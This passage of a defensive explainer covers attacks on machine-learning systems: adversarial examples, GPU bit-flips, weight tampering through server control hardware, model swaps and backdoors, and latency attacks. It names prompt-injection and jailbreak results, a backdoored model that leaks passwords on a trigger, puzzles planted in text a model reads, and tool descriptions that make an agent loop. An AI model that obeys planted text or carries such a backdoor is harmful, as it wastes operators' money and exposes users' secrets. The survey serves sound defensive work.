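The best-tested defence is adversarial training. For each batch of training pictures, the program first attacks the current model to find changes to the pictures that increase its error. It then trains the model on the altered pictures with their correct labels. If each attack takes ten steps, training needs about eleven times as much computation as usual.

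Researchers often measure the result on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. In the usual test, the attacker may change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The first two rows below come from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). The third comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), which used a stronger set of attacks.

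| Model | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (2017) | about 95% | under 5% |
| Adversarial training (2017) | about 87% | about 46% |
| Adversarial training at large scale (2024) | about 94% | about 74% |

The 2024 result beat the previous best by about three percentage points, using a very large amount of computation and many artificially generated training pictures. The model still got a quarter of the attacked pictures wrong, on a task with only ten possible answers.

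Adversarial training also protects mainly against the kind of change that the developer trained on. A sticker changes a small area a great deal and leaves the rest alone, so a good score on this benchmark is weak evidence of resistance to stickers. The loss of ordinary accuracy matters more to the operator than it might appear from these figures. As an illustration, if adversarial training lowered the number of cracks found among the 500 test photographs from 475 to 445, the operator would miss 30 more real defects to guard against an attack that may never happen.

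### Guarantees and what they cost

A certified defence proves that no change below a certain size can alter the answer. The proof is short for the linear camera model. The absolute values of its weights add up to 500, so changing every input by at most ε moves the score by at most 500ε. A score of 3 therefore stays positive if ε is below 3/500, or 0.006.

Large neural networks need a different method. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, make many copies of a picture, add random noise to each and let the model vote on them. If the winning answer gets a share *p* of the votes and the noise has a standard deviation of σ, no change smaller than

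*R* = σ · Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the outcome, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and *p* = 97.7%, Φ⁻¹(*p*) is 2 and *R* is 0.5. In practice a program can only estimate *p* from a sample, so it uses a cautious lower estimate, and there remains a small chance that the certificate is wrong.

*R* measures the size of the whole change, as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. Spread evenly over a picture with 150,000 values, a change of 0.5 is about a third of one brightness level per value. For changes of this size, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of test pictures from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2023) raised this to 71% in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* by using another model to remove the noise before the vote.

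The guarantee holds, but only for very small changes, and each answer takes much more computation. With 1,000 noisy copies of each picture, the operator's model would have to process 40 million pictures a week instead of 40,000.

### Why many published defences failed

Many defences worked in their inventors' tests because the tests used weak attacks. Suppose the camera model first rounds every brightness value to the nearest 0.1. A tiny change to an input then usually has no effect on the score, so the gradient is zero, the one-step formula changes nothing, and the defence appears perfect.

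An attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it while computing the gradient and apply the same changes of 0.01 as before. If the values are evenly spread, about a tenth of them cross a rounding boundary, and each of these changes by 0.1. The score moves by 100 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 5, the same as without the defence.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) called this effect obfuscated gradients. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted. Seven relied on the effect, and the researchers broke six of those completely and one partly. Researchers have repeated the mistake with language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are requests worded to make a model ignore its rules. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more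 than 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the inventors had reported attack success rates near zero.

A buyer should therefore ask who tested the defence, whether the testers knew how it worked, and how long they tried to break it. A low success rate for attacks designed before the defence existed is weak evidence that it works.

The operator also needs to know who can choose the model's inputs and how often they can try again. A bank's fraud model is badly exposed, because criminals choose their own transactions and learn from each refusal. The camera model is much less exposed, because the pictures come from the operator's own drones. An attacker would have to break into the link or climb the pylon, and anyone able to climb the pylon could do more serious damage than hiding a crack. Random human checks are probably enough for the camera model. If inspectors look at 2%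 of the pictures that the model passes as sound, they have a 64% chance of seeing at least one of 50 altered ones (illustrative figures). They need to look for cracks rather than signs of tampering, because the alteration may be invisible.

### What one flipped bit does to a weight

An attacker who can change the weights does not need to craft inputs, and sometimes one binary digit is enough. Many models store each weight in 16 bits: one for the sign, five for an exponent *e* and ten for a fraction *m*. The value is

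± 2^(*e* − 15) × (1 + *m*/1,024).

For a weight of 0.5, *e* is 14, or 01110 in binary, and *m* is 0. Flipping the first exponent bit gives 11110, which is 30, and the weight becomes 2¹⁵ = 32,768. A single weight this large can overwhelm the rest of the model's computation. Flipping the last bit of the fraction instead gives 0.5005, which hardly matters.

A flip can also make a weight too small. The weight of 50 in the operator's load forecast has a 1 in the first exponent bit. Flipping that bit to 0 divides the weight by 65,536, and the forecast for a cold evening falls from 3,400 MW to 3,000 MW (illustrative). That is the normal figure for a mild evening, so the error would not look like a computer fault.

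### Flipping bits in graphics memory

Memory chips store bits as electric charge in rows of cells. The Rowhammer attack reads one row many times in quick succession, which makes charge leak from the cells in neighbouring rows and flips some bits before the chip next refreshes them. Researchers had known for a decade that this worked on ordinary memory. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first to show it working on a separate graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most large models.

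The experiment used an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation GPU with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory. The attacker has an ordinary account and shares the GPU with the victim, and their programs take turns running on it. The attacker first hammers its own memory to find weak cells, then releases the memory around one of them. When the victim's program loads its weights into that space, the attacker hammers the neighbouring rows again.

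The researchers found only eight flips in the four memory banks they tested. They tried four of the eight on five image models with 16-bit weights. The two that hit the first exponent bit ruined every model's accuracy. For example, ResNet50's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 80.26% to 0.08%, which is no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. The two that hit the fraction changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. These are the worst results from 50 attempts with each flip, but with one of the damaging flips, eight attempts were enough on average to destroy nearly all accuracy. None of the flips hit the first exponent bit of a 32-bit weight.

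Two papers from 2026, by overlapping teams at the University of Toronto, go further. The attack in *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) flips bits in the page tables, the records that determine which program may use which part of memory. This gives the attacker access to all of the GPU's memory. The attacker can then change one instruction in a mathematical library that the model uses. This cuts accuracy from as much as 80% to 0% without changing any weights, so checking the weights would not reveal the attack.

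In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) read the memory rows next to the target more often than they read the decoy rows that occupy the chip's built-in protection. This produced about 7,000 times as many bit flips on the A6000 as GPUHammer did. They also tested three related GPUs, of which the A5000 was the most vulnerable, with more than 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte.

| Attack | Flips per gigabyte, RTX A6000 | Result without error correction | Result with error correction |
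|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | 16 | ResNet50 accuracy from 80.26% to 0.08% | Memory corrects the flips |
| GPUBreach (2026) | 45 | Accuracy from up to 80% to 0%; control of the whole server | Memory corrects the flips |
| GPUThor (2026) | 114,488 | Control of the whole server in about a minute | About one GPU crash an hour; control of the whole server after four days' preparation |

Error-correcting memory (ECC) stores extra bits with the data so it can repair one flipped bit in a small block and detect two. On the A6000 it takes up about 6.5% of the memory and slows AI programs by 3 to 10%. Partly for that reason, some owners leave it off, and GPUBreach found two cloud providers that left it off by default.

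GPUThor defeats ECC by flipping several bits in one block of memory. Two flips usually stop every program on the GPU until somebody resets it. Three can make ECC change the wrong bit, leaving false data without raising an alarm. Tests with ECC on produced 94 errors that it detected but could not repair and one that it missed. An attacker would therefore have great difficulty altering a particular weight undetected while ECC is on. The more realistic danger is that an attacker crashes the GPU or takes over the server.

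All these attackers need to run programs on the GPU, so if only the camera model runs on the operator's GPU, an outsider has to break in first. Sharing the GPU with other tenants in a cloud is riskier. The risk also depends on the hardware. GPUHammer produced no bit flips on NVIDIA's A100, a data-centre GPU with a different kind of memory, and Lin and colleagues found none with GPUThor on the newer GDDR6 models they tried. That may change, since the GPUBreach paper interprets NVIDIA's security notice as suggesting that several generations may be affected.

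### Changing weights through a server's control hardware

In October 2026 the security company Eclypsium demonstrated a more precise way to change weights in memory. According to *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*, a CNN report carried by Scripps News, the researchers greatly increased the probability that a model assigned to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another test, a model told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital.

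The attack goes through small secondary computers inside the server. A baseboard management controller (BMC) lets administrators restart and repair a server remotely, even when its operating system has crashed. A data processing unit (DPU) handles the server's network traffic and storage. A DPU can read and write the server's main memory directly, so an attacker who controls it can change a model's weights without logging in to the server. Eclypsium says that this takes less than a minute and that the user notices nothing.

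The attack requires the attacker to be on a network that reaches the DPU or the BMC, and the owner to have switched off certain security settings. NVIDIA, whose platform Eclypsium used, replied that it "did not identify anything the industry wasn't previously aware of" and that strong memory access protections can block the attack. Two independent hardware experts who reviewed the findings for CNN found them credible. One said the attack was fundamentally the same as other attacks through direct memory access.

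NVIDIA's reply and the experts' judgement are compatible. The technique is old, and Eclypsium's new contribution was to show that it can steer a model's answers. Eclypsium sells hardware security products and has an interest in the subject, but NVIDIA does not dispute in its reply that the attack works when the protections are off. *Bootkit in front of a bootkit* describes a related step, in which Lyakhov bypassed the start-up protection of an NVIDIA BlueField-3 DPU and attacked the host's memory from there.

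The most alarming use of altered weights would be to change a narrow set of answers. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, quotes Eclypsium's warning that a subtle change could bias a coding model towards "selecting an unsafe dependency". The demonstration supports the claim that changed weights can change particular answers, but it does not show how often an attacker could make such a narrow change without damaging other answers.

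The first condition is easier to meet than it should be. Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026) reports 36,872 baseboard management controllers (BMCs) on the public internet. Two-thirds gave out data derived from a password before anyone had logged in, so an attacker can guess the password offline without causing a failed login. Network World's *Out of band, out of mind* reports that a broader scan found about 51,000, and that after HD Moore's disclosures in August 2026 an attacker could get into roughly one in three controllers on internal networks without cracking a password. Eclypsium's *Revisiting bare metal server security in the age of AI* reports that the US cyber security agency CISA has added a flaw in widely used BMC software to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited.

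None of these figures is a count of attacks on AI models. The scans cover servers of all kinds, and an attacker who gets into a controller cannot always reach the memory that holds the weights.

### Whether saved checkpoints would reveal the change

Banerjee and Aarne give direct changes to weights a lower priority than poisoned training data because deleted or noisy weights are easy to notice when compared with checkpoints. Checkpoints are copies of a model that AI companies save throughout training, along with each copy's error.

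This argument works well for crude damage to a stored model but less well for a change to a narrow subject, because the score on a test of 10,000 questions with three on that subject can fall by at most 0.03 percentage points. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes an experiment in which Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters. A company with the original file could find that change by comparing the two files number by number. But the operator did not train its camera model from scratch and has no checkpoints from the supplier's training.

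The argument fails for weights changed only in the memory of a running server. Suppose an attacker changes the forecasting model's weight from 50 to 45, as in the earlier example, but only in the server's memory. An engineer who becomes suspicious will find that the file on disk still matches the approved copy. Restarting the server reloads the correct weights and erases the evidence. Before restarting, the engineer should therefore save a copy of the memory, or at least record the model's answers to some fixed test inputs.

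Banerjee and Aarne's ranking may still be right for AI companies. Anyone can try to poison public web pages, while changing weights in memory requires access to the server or its control hardware. The operator should rank the threats differently, because its staff and contractors already have that access and it does very little training on public data.

### Replacing the whole model

Banerjee and Aarne are more worried about model swaps, in which an attacker replaces the real model with a poisoned one prepared separately. Loss curves from training can't reveal the swap if nobody tests the replacement, and even if someone does, a well-made replacement performs normally.

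Hiding a backdoor in a model does not require much money. Help Net Security reports that the security company ProjectDiscovery hid one in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a freely downloadable model from Alibaba, using a public dataset and one rented GPU. When a coding tool ran the altered model and the trigger appeared, the model leaked the project's passwords and keys. The researchers altered their own copy, so the test shows that the preparation is cheap but is not evidence that anybody has distributed such a model.

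The article also describes joint guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA, which advises organisations to verify a model's origin before testing it. The guidance states, "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves." A publisher signs the weights file with a secret key, and the recipient checks the signature with the matching public key. If a model has no signature, the guidance recommends recording its integrity as an open risk.

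Signing a model costs almost nothing, and Banerjee and Aarne recommend it at every stage of development. It has the same weaknesses as signing a dataset, and it can't protect the operator's assistant, because the vendor runs that model and could replace it at any time. The operator can only use the contract to require notice of model changes, and repeat a fixed set of questions to see whether the answers shift.

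### Checking weights when they load and while they run

Every time the server loads the weights, it should check the signature against the data it puts into memory. If it checks the file and then reads it again to load the weights, an attacker can switch files in between.

A program can catch changes made after loading by regularly hashing the weights in the GPU's memory. If this takes two seconds for the camera model and the server does it once an hour (illustrative figures), it uses less than 0.1% of the server's time. If a check fails, the operator knows that the problem began within the last hour and has about 240 pictures to inspect again.

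This check catches a flipped bit, but it would miss the altered library in GPUBreach unless the program also checks the code. An attacker who controls the server's memory can also change the checking program so that it always reports success. The operator can make this harder by sending test photographs from another machine and comparing the model's exact scores with stored ones. Two correct runs of the same software should agree except for tiny rounding differences, so this test is much more sensitive than counting right answers. It can still miss a change that acts only on a rare trigger.

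Reloading verified weights every night also limits how long a change to the weights in memory can last. This takes few resources, but an attacker who still has access can repeat the change.

ECC should be enabled on any GPU that supports it and runs an important model. This can make inspection results take up to 10% longer, a delay the operator can accept. Administrators should also watch the count of corrected errors, because a sudden rise may indicate hammering. The GPUThor paper warns that this counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors. ECC does not protect against Eclypsium's attack, because a false weight written through the normal write path is stored as correct data, with matching check bits.

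### What hardware attestation can prove

Attestation lets a server prove what software it started. As the server starts, a protected part of the hardware computes a hash of each component and signs the hashes with a key that never leaves the chip. A separate service compares the hashes with approved values. It can keep the model's weights encrypted and release the decryption key only if all the hashes match.

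NVIDIA combines this with confidential computing, which stops a machine's administrators from accessing the memory of programs running on it. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* states that people with privileged access to the host, storage or network should not be able to see the weights. It excludes physical attacks, side channels (clues such as timing or power use), flaws in the program that runs the model, and a dishonest administrator of the attestation service. Most of the protections it lists concern reading data, so the operator should ask its supplier whether the DPU or another device can write to the protected memory.

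Attestation describes the server only at the moment of measurement, so it does not show that the weights are still intact hours later. It also proves little if the chip itself is malicious. Researchers at the Universities of Tennessee and Florida demonstrated this with HAMLOCK, an attack described in Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* (2026). They changed the weights of at most three neurons so that these produced unusually high values when a picture contained a trigger. A hidden circuit in the chip detected the values and forced the wrong answer. The simplest version of the attack worked on every picture with the trigger, but on an ordinary chip the same model got fewer than 1% of those pictures wrong. Two well-known backdoor detection programs did not detect the backdoor. HAMLOCK requires access to both the model and the chip's design, so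 it matters mainly to organisations that order custom chips from outside firms. They should test the model on the chip that will run it, although this helps only if a test picture happens to contain the trigger.

### Isolating the management network

The cheapest defence against Eclypsium's attack is to keep attackers away from the control hardware. The operator should put its BMCs and DPU management ports on a separate network that only a few administrators can reach, and should scan to confirm the separation, because it can break by accident. According to Network World, the BMC and the main computer share one network port on many servers. After a reset, the BMC can get an address on the ordinary office network.

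The operator should also replace factory passwords. Supermicro, whose servers are common in data centres, prints a random password of ten capital letters on each machine. That allows about 141 trillion combinations, but researchers cited by Help Net Security estimate that eight GPUs could try them all in about an hour. A longer password solves this problem, but some software flaws let an attacker in without a password. Fixing those flaws requires updates, and installing them usually means taking the server out of service for a while.

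If an attacker gets in anyway, a component called the IOMMU limits the damage by restricting which parts of memory each attached device may use. According to the GPUThor paper, Ubuntu, a widely used operating system, often leaves it off by default, so the operator needs to check the setting on every server. The protection is incomplete, because Lin and colleagues took over a server with the IOMMU on by corrupting data that the GPU was allowed to write and that the server's driver trusted.

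## Protecting running services from inputs that waste computation

A latency attack can make a model's answers arrive too late or cost too much to be useful. The attacker needs no access to the weights, and the answers may still be correct.

Not every model is exposed to these attacks. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (Raptis and Stratigopoulos, 2026) points out that an ordinary neural network does almost the same number of multiplications for every input, so a photograph of fog takes as much computation as one of a crowded substation. The amount of computation varies when an intermediate result determines how much work comes next. In most latency attacks, according to the September survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a step inside the system receives far more items than an ordinary input of the same size would produce and has to process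 them all.

Their baseline for work amplification is the median work for comparable ordinary inputs, so the factor depends on which inputs are treated as comparable. The 12,000-token answer in the earlier example has a factor of 40 compared with ordinary questions, but 10 compared with difficult questions that take 1,200 tokens (illustrative figures).

A network flooding attack sends so many requests, or such large ones, that bandwidth or connections run out. Administrators respond by limiting the number and size of requests. A latency attack can pass both limits because a single request of ordinary size causes extra computation inside the model.

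### Surplus boxes in object detection

The operator's camera model draws a box around each suspected defect. Detectors like this first propose many overlapping boxes. A step called non-maximum suppression then keeps the best box for each object and deletes near-duplicates. Common versions compare the boxes in pairs, so the work grows roughly with the square of the number of boxes. A hundred boxes make 4,950 pairs, and 10,000 boxes make about 50 million.

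An attacker can alter a picture so that the detector proposes thousands of boxes around nothing. Gu and colleagues describe an attack called Groundswell that raised the number of boxes from 101 to about 19,000. The total time per picture rose much less, from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds, and the detector found only 18% of the objects it had found before. With a milder version, the detector still found 64% of those objects, but the time rose only to 24 milliseconds. An attacker who wants a long delay may therefore have to accept errors that an accuracy test would reveal.

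Monteuuis and colleagues, an independent team, re-tested four published attacks of this kind on 15 versions of YOLO, a widely used family of detectors. According to Gu and colleagues, the attacks did not carry over to other versions or sizes of the detector. Monteuuis and colleagues also calculated that the attacks could not cause delays of 100 to 500 ms if a GPU compared the boxes. On an ordinary processor, the delay depended on how many boxes the detector could propose. YOLOv5 allows 25,000, enough for a delay of about two seconds, while YOLOv8 allows 8,000 and stayed below half a second.

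### Savings that an attacker can cancel

Many models save work on easy inputs. A model with early exits checks its confidence partway through and stops if that is high enough. Suppose the camera model stops after a quarter of its work on 70% of pictures and runs in full on the rest (illustrative figures). On average it does 0.7 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.475 of the full work. An attacker who keeps the model's confidence too low to stop early on any picture raises this to 1, about 2.1 times as much. The attack cannot raise it further, because the model has no more layers to run.

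In an experiment called DeepSloth, a small device handled easy pictures itself and sent hard ones to a cloud server. The attack pushed at least 96% of pictures to the cloud and raised the average delay to about 11 ms. Gu and colleagues note that this was about 22 times the normal delay for one collection of pictures but only 1.5 times for another, because the device normally handled fewer pictures from the second collection itself.

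A sponge example is an input crafted to use as much energy or time as possible. Some specialised chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero, so a sponge example for an image model is designed to leave fewer zeros to skip. The original experiments found a modest effect on image models, but the evidence for it is weak. Gu and colleagues report that te Lintelo, Koffas and Picek (2024), in *The SkipSponge Attack*, could not reproduce the results and measured an energy increase of at most about 3%. Ordinary GPUs generally do not skip zeros, so they have no such savings to lose.

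Monitoring the share of zeros might expose a sponge example, but it would also raise false alarms. *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (2024) found that uniform pictures have much the same effect as crafted ones. A drone photograph that is mostly grey sky could therefore look like an attack.

An attacker who can influence training or edit the weights can make a model use more energy on every input. Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022) did this in *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* by controlling a small part of the training process. In their simulation of a specialised chip, energy use rose by up to 57% while accuracy changed by no more than three percentage points. te Lintelo and colleagues edited a trained model directly and raised its energy use by between 1.4 and 13.1%. Increases of this size would not stop the operator's inspections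 but could raise its electricity bill for months.

Battery-powered sensors have little energy to spare. Some use spiking neural networks, in which a neuron uses energy mainly when it sends a signal. Raptis and Stratigopoulos increased the work of such networks by a factor of 1.5 to 2.6 with inputs crafted one at a time. A single pattern that an attacker could reuse on every input increased it by 9 to 24%. They estimated the energy from the number of operations and did not measure it on a chip.

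### Overlong output and reasoning

Attackers can waste much more computation on language models, because the model determines when its answer ends. The original sponge experiments often increased both delay and energy use on language models by a factor of about 30, according to the summary quoted in Schneier on Security's *Attacking the Performance of Machine Learning Systems*.

Part of the extra work came from how the input was split into tokens. In the researchers' example, the 16-character word "Athazagoraphobia" becomes four tokens, while the string "A/h/z/g/r/p/p/i/", also 16 characters, becomes 16. A limit on characters therefore does not limit the work. With a 50-character text, the researchers increased the response time of Microsoft's Azure translation service, a real commercial service, from 1 ms to 6 seconds. The paper dates from 2021, however, and the factor of 6,000 is so high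 largely because the normal response time was very short.

Later attacks mostly lengthen the output. A model ends its answer by producing a special end token, and the attacker looks for a prompt that makes this token improbable. If that works completely, the model writes until it reaches the maximum length its owner has set. For an assistant that normally writes 300 tokens, a maximum of 4,096 allows an amplification factor of about 14, and a maximum of 32,768 allows about 109. A large factor reported in a paper may therefore depend as much on the owner's length limit as on the attack.

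Reasoning models are also vulnerable because they write out intermediate steps before they answer. In an attack called OverThink, researchers hid irrelevant puzzles in public text that a model would read while answering a user's question. According to Gu and colleagues, the model used up to 46 times as many reasoning tokens and still gave correct answers. An attacker could plant such a puzzle in a ticket that the operator's assistant reads, and the engineer who asked the question would notice only a delay.

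Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkTrap*, searched for short prompts that produce very long answers without knowing anything about the model's interior:

1. A program takes a list of 20 numbers and converts it into a 20-token prompt, using the vocabulary of a publicly available model.
2. It sends the prompt to the target and counts the tokens in the answer.
3. It keeps the lists that produced the longest answers, varies them and tries again.

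In June and July 2025, they tried this on eight models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and stopped each answer at 4,096 tokens. For four of the models, the search needed only 10,000 tokens, which cost about $0.10 on Gemini, to find a prompt that reached this limit. The other four needed up to 100,000. Prompts found for one model mostly produced fewer than 800 tokens on unrelated models, but they worked better on models fine-tuned on the same data.

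For ethical reasons, Li and colleagues measured the effect of the attack on their own server instead of trying to overload the commercial services. The server ran a model with 8 billion parameters on four gaming GPUs and allowed answers of up to 32,768 tokens. They sent ten attack prompts a minute, each of which kept the server busy for about four minutes. After about 80 prompts the GPUs ran out of memory, and many requests failed.

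### Whether a long answer delays other users

Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, argue that attacks like these do little harm to other users of a modern service. They tested vLLM, a widely used program for running language models for several users at once. vLLM uses continuous batching, in which the GPU produces the next token for a group of requests together and a new request joins as soon as another finishes. A very long answer takes up one place in the group, while short answers continue to pass through the others. Even when 50 to 75% of requests were attacks, normal users waited only 3 to 5.7% longer for their first token.

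They then attacked the program that decides which requests run. While a model writes, the GPU stores intermediate results for every token so far in the key-value cache. The attacker first fills the cache with long answers. The request at the front of the queue then cannot start, and those behind it have to wait, even if they are small enough to fit. Next, the attacker adds small requests, which force the server to interrupt running answers and later recompute or reload their stored results. Tokens arrive more slowly as the cache fills, so the attacker can estimate how full it is by timing the answers to ordinary requests.

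The average wait for the first token rose from 0.15 to 11.05 seconds on Qwen3-8B, a freely downloadable model. On Gemma 3, a slightly larger one, it rose from 0.13 to 97.83 seconds, about 742 times as long. Each attack cost less than a dollar at the token prices the researchers assumed.

Their results also weaken their claim about the older attacks. In the main comparison, one attack that only lengthened answers, without any special timing, raised the wait on Gemma 3 from 0.13 to 10.55 seconds. Their mathematical argument for the protection assumes that the server has spare memory, so long answers are mostly harmless to others until the memory fills up. This probably explains much of the difference from the collapse that Li and colleagues observed on a server that had little memory and ran on a general-purpose software library.

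None of these experiments caused an outage on a current commercial service. Li and colleagues tested commercial models that have since been replaced, and measured only the length of their answers. The vLLM experiments used recent software in its default configuration, but with small open models and mostly on one GPU. Spreading the model over eight GPUs gave it enough memory to defeat the attack. The results are most relevant to an organisation that runs its own open model on modest hardware. A large provider has more memory and may use limits that Wang and colleagues left out of their tests.

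### Why a few expensive requests can fill a queue

A server can seem to have plenty of spare capacity and still be close to trouble. Suppose requests arrive at random times at an average rate λ, and one server deals with them one at a time in order of arrival. If *S* is the time a request takes and E denotes an average, the load is ρ = λE[*S*], the share of time the server is busy. The Pollaczek-Khinchine formula, a standard result in queueing theory, gives the average wait before service starts:

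*W* = λE[*S*²] / (2(1 − ρ)).

If every request takes one unit of time and 0.6 requests arrive per unit, the load is 60% and the average wait is 0.6 × 1 / (2 × 0.4) = 0.75 units.

Suppose 2% of the requests take 30 units instead. The average of *S* is then 0.98 + 0.02 × 30 = 1.58, so the load rises to 0.6 × 1.58 = 94.8%. The average of *S*² is 0.98 + 0.02 × 900 = 18.98, so the wait becomes 0.6 × 18.98 / (2 × 0.052), or about 110 units. If the server stops every request after 5 units, the load falls to 64.8% and the wait to about 1.3 units. All figures are illustrative. In the last column below, one unit is two seconds.

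| Case | Load | Average wait in units | Average wait in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests take 1 unit | 60% | 0.75 | 1.5 seconds |
| 2% of requests take 30 units | 94.8% | 110 | 3 minutes 39 seconds |
| Same requests, cut off after 5 units | 64.8% | 1.3 | 2.5 seconds |
| Same requests, in six pieces of 5 units | 94.8% | 23 | 46 seconds |

Most of the increase in the average wait comes from short requests getting stuck behind long ones, and only a small part comes from higher load. If every request took one unit at the same 94.8% load, the average wait would be about 9 units.

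The calculation assumes that computation-heavy requests replace ordinary ones, so the total number of arrivals stays the same. If they were added to the ordinary traffic instead, the wait would be about 143 units. The formula also gives a long-run average, and a short attack would end before the queue grew that long. If the share of computation-heavy requests rose above about 2.3%, work would arrive faster than the server could finish it, and the wait would have no stable average.

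The result for the cap assumes that users never resubmit the 25 units of work it cuts off, but those with a legitimate 30-unit question might. If all of that work returned in separate 5-unit pieces at random times, the load would again be 94.8% and the average wait about 23 units. Breaking up long requests therefore accounts for most of the drop in average wait from 110 to 1.3 units, and leaving work undone accounts for the rest.

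Continuous batching is closer to a server that divides its time equally among all current requests than to one that handles a single request at a time. When time is divided equally, a one-unit request at load ρ takes 1/(1 − ρ) units from start to finish, which is 2.5 units at 60% load and 19 at 94.8%. Nineteen units is still slow, but much better than 110.

### When a slow model becomes a failed system

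A high amplification factor does not by itself mean that anything has failed. Gu and colleagues give a simple formula for a system whose steps run one after another. If an attack makes one step *A* times slower, and that step normally takes a share *f* of the total time, the whole system becomes

1 + *f*(*A* − 1)

times slower. If the system normally takes a time *T* and has a deadline *D*, it misses the deadline only when *A* exceeds 1 + (*D*/*T* − 1)/*f*.

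Suppose the operator needs 40 hours to process a week's drone pictures, and comparing boxes takes 10% of that time (illustrative figures). The deadline is 168 hours, the full week, so this step would have to become 33 times slower on every picture before a backlog built up. Now suppose a drone uses the same model to steer, needs an answer within 50 ms and normally gets one in 40 ms. If the same step becomes 3.5 times slower, it uses up the remaining 10 ms, and the drone may hit the line.

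The effect can also build up from one input to the next. Software that follows moving objects keeps a list of those it has recently detected, and an attack called SlowTrack filled this list with objects that did not exist. In one test, the list's average length grew from about 20 entries to 1,678, and the tracking step slowed from 3 to 140 ms per picture.

An attack that wastes computation on a shared server may delay users who had no contact with the attacker. In an experiment called GateDrain, devices answered easy requests themselves and sent uncertain ones to a shared cloud server. Altered pictures raised the share of requests sent to the cloud from 46.3% to 99.9%, which roughly doubled the demand on the server. In one simulation, the server was already near capacity, so the 99th-percentile delay for normal users' requests rose about tenfold.

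The outcome then depends on the fallback, which is the simpler method or human procedure that takes over. In a driving simulator, the SlowTrack attack caused crashes in about 95% of runs, compared with about 30% for earlier attacks. A car that stopped safely whenever its camera processing fell behind would have been delayed instead of crashing.

The operator needs a timer that starts the fallback while there is still time to complete it. If an engineer has six minutes to choose a switching step and needs five to find it in the printed procedure, the timer can allow the assistant only one minute to answer.

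### Attacks that run up the bill

Many organisations pay for a language model by the token. An attack can then be expensive without delaying anyone, because the provider simply supplies more computing power and charges for it. (Attackers can also run up bills with stolen accounts, but that requires a break-in.)

Agents that use software tools are particularly exposed. In the experiment Beyond Max Tokens, summarised by Gu and colleagues, researchers changed only the text that describes a tool to the agent. The agent then called the tool repeatedly and used more than 60,000 tokens, but still completed its task. The cost of answering a question rose by a factor of up to 658.

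Suppose engineers ask the operator's assistant 20,000 questions a month, each answer has 300 tokens, and the vendor charges $10 per million tokens (illustrative figures). The monthly bill is $60. Gu and colleagues report an attack in which planted documents made answers up to 13.1 times as long. If the attack affected a tenth of the questions, the bill would rise to about $133, an increase hardly large enough to justify an investigation. If the assistant could use tools and the same share of questions cost 658 times as much, the bill would be about $4,000.

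Attackers usually have to pay for the questions they send, but when they plant a document or a tool description, the victim pays. A monthly spending limit protects the budget, but the service stops when the money runs out, so the attacker causes an outage instead. Limiting the tokens and tool calls for each question contains the damage earlier. An alert at, for example, twice the usual daily cost would give the operator time to find the cause.

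### Limits before and after the expensive step

A limit reduces the work of a step only if it applies before that work is done. Monteuuis and colleagues lowered the maximum number of boxes that non-maximum suppression could output from 300 to 10. Under attack, the detector then reported 6 to 8 boxes instead of 152 to 300. Gu and colleagues point out that the software had already compared all the candidates by then, so the limit did not speed up this step and protected only the later ones. To reduce the comparison work, an engineer has to limit the number of candidates that enter the step.

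A defence called TrackShield limits the objects compared in the tracking step, which the SlowTrack attack overloads. This reduced the time per picture from 140 to 13 ms, but tracking remained inaccurate under attack.

These limits also discard real objects in crowded scenes. If the operator allowed ten defects per picture, the system could leave some of the most important defects unmarked in a photograph of a storm-damaged pylon. The system should at least report that it reached the limit, so that somebody looks at the whole picture.

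A cap on a language model's output length directly limits the computation used to generate a response, because the server can stop generation at the last permitted token. The cap does not limit the computation needed to process a long input. An instruction to answer briefly does not enforce a limit, because the model may still produce a long answer.

The right cap is hard to choose. On the small server that Li and colleagues overloaded, a cap of 1,024 tokens helped very little, and even 256 left the service noticeably slow. A cap of 128 kept it stable but would make the assistant useless for most technical questions. A better server would cope with a higher cap. Any cap affects people with the hardest questions most. An engineer could receive a switching procedure that breaks off before the step for earthing the line, and might not realise it is incomplete. The assistant should clearly mark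 a truncated answer and let the engineer ask for the rest.

Detecting malicious requests avoids this problem in principle, but it has worked badly so far. Gu and colleagues report that prompts from the ReasoningBomb attack got past three kinds of detector more than 98% of the time. Difficult legitimate questions also take a lot of computation, so the amount of computation alone cannot distinguish them from attacks.

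### Quotas, separate queues and fixed-cost models

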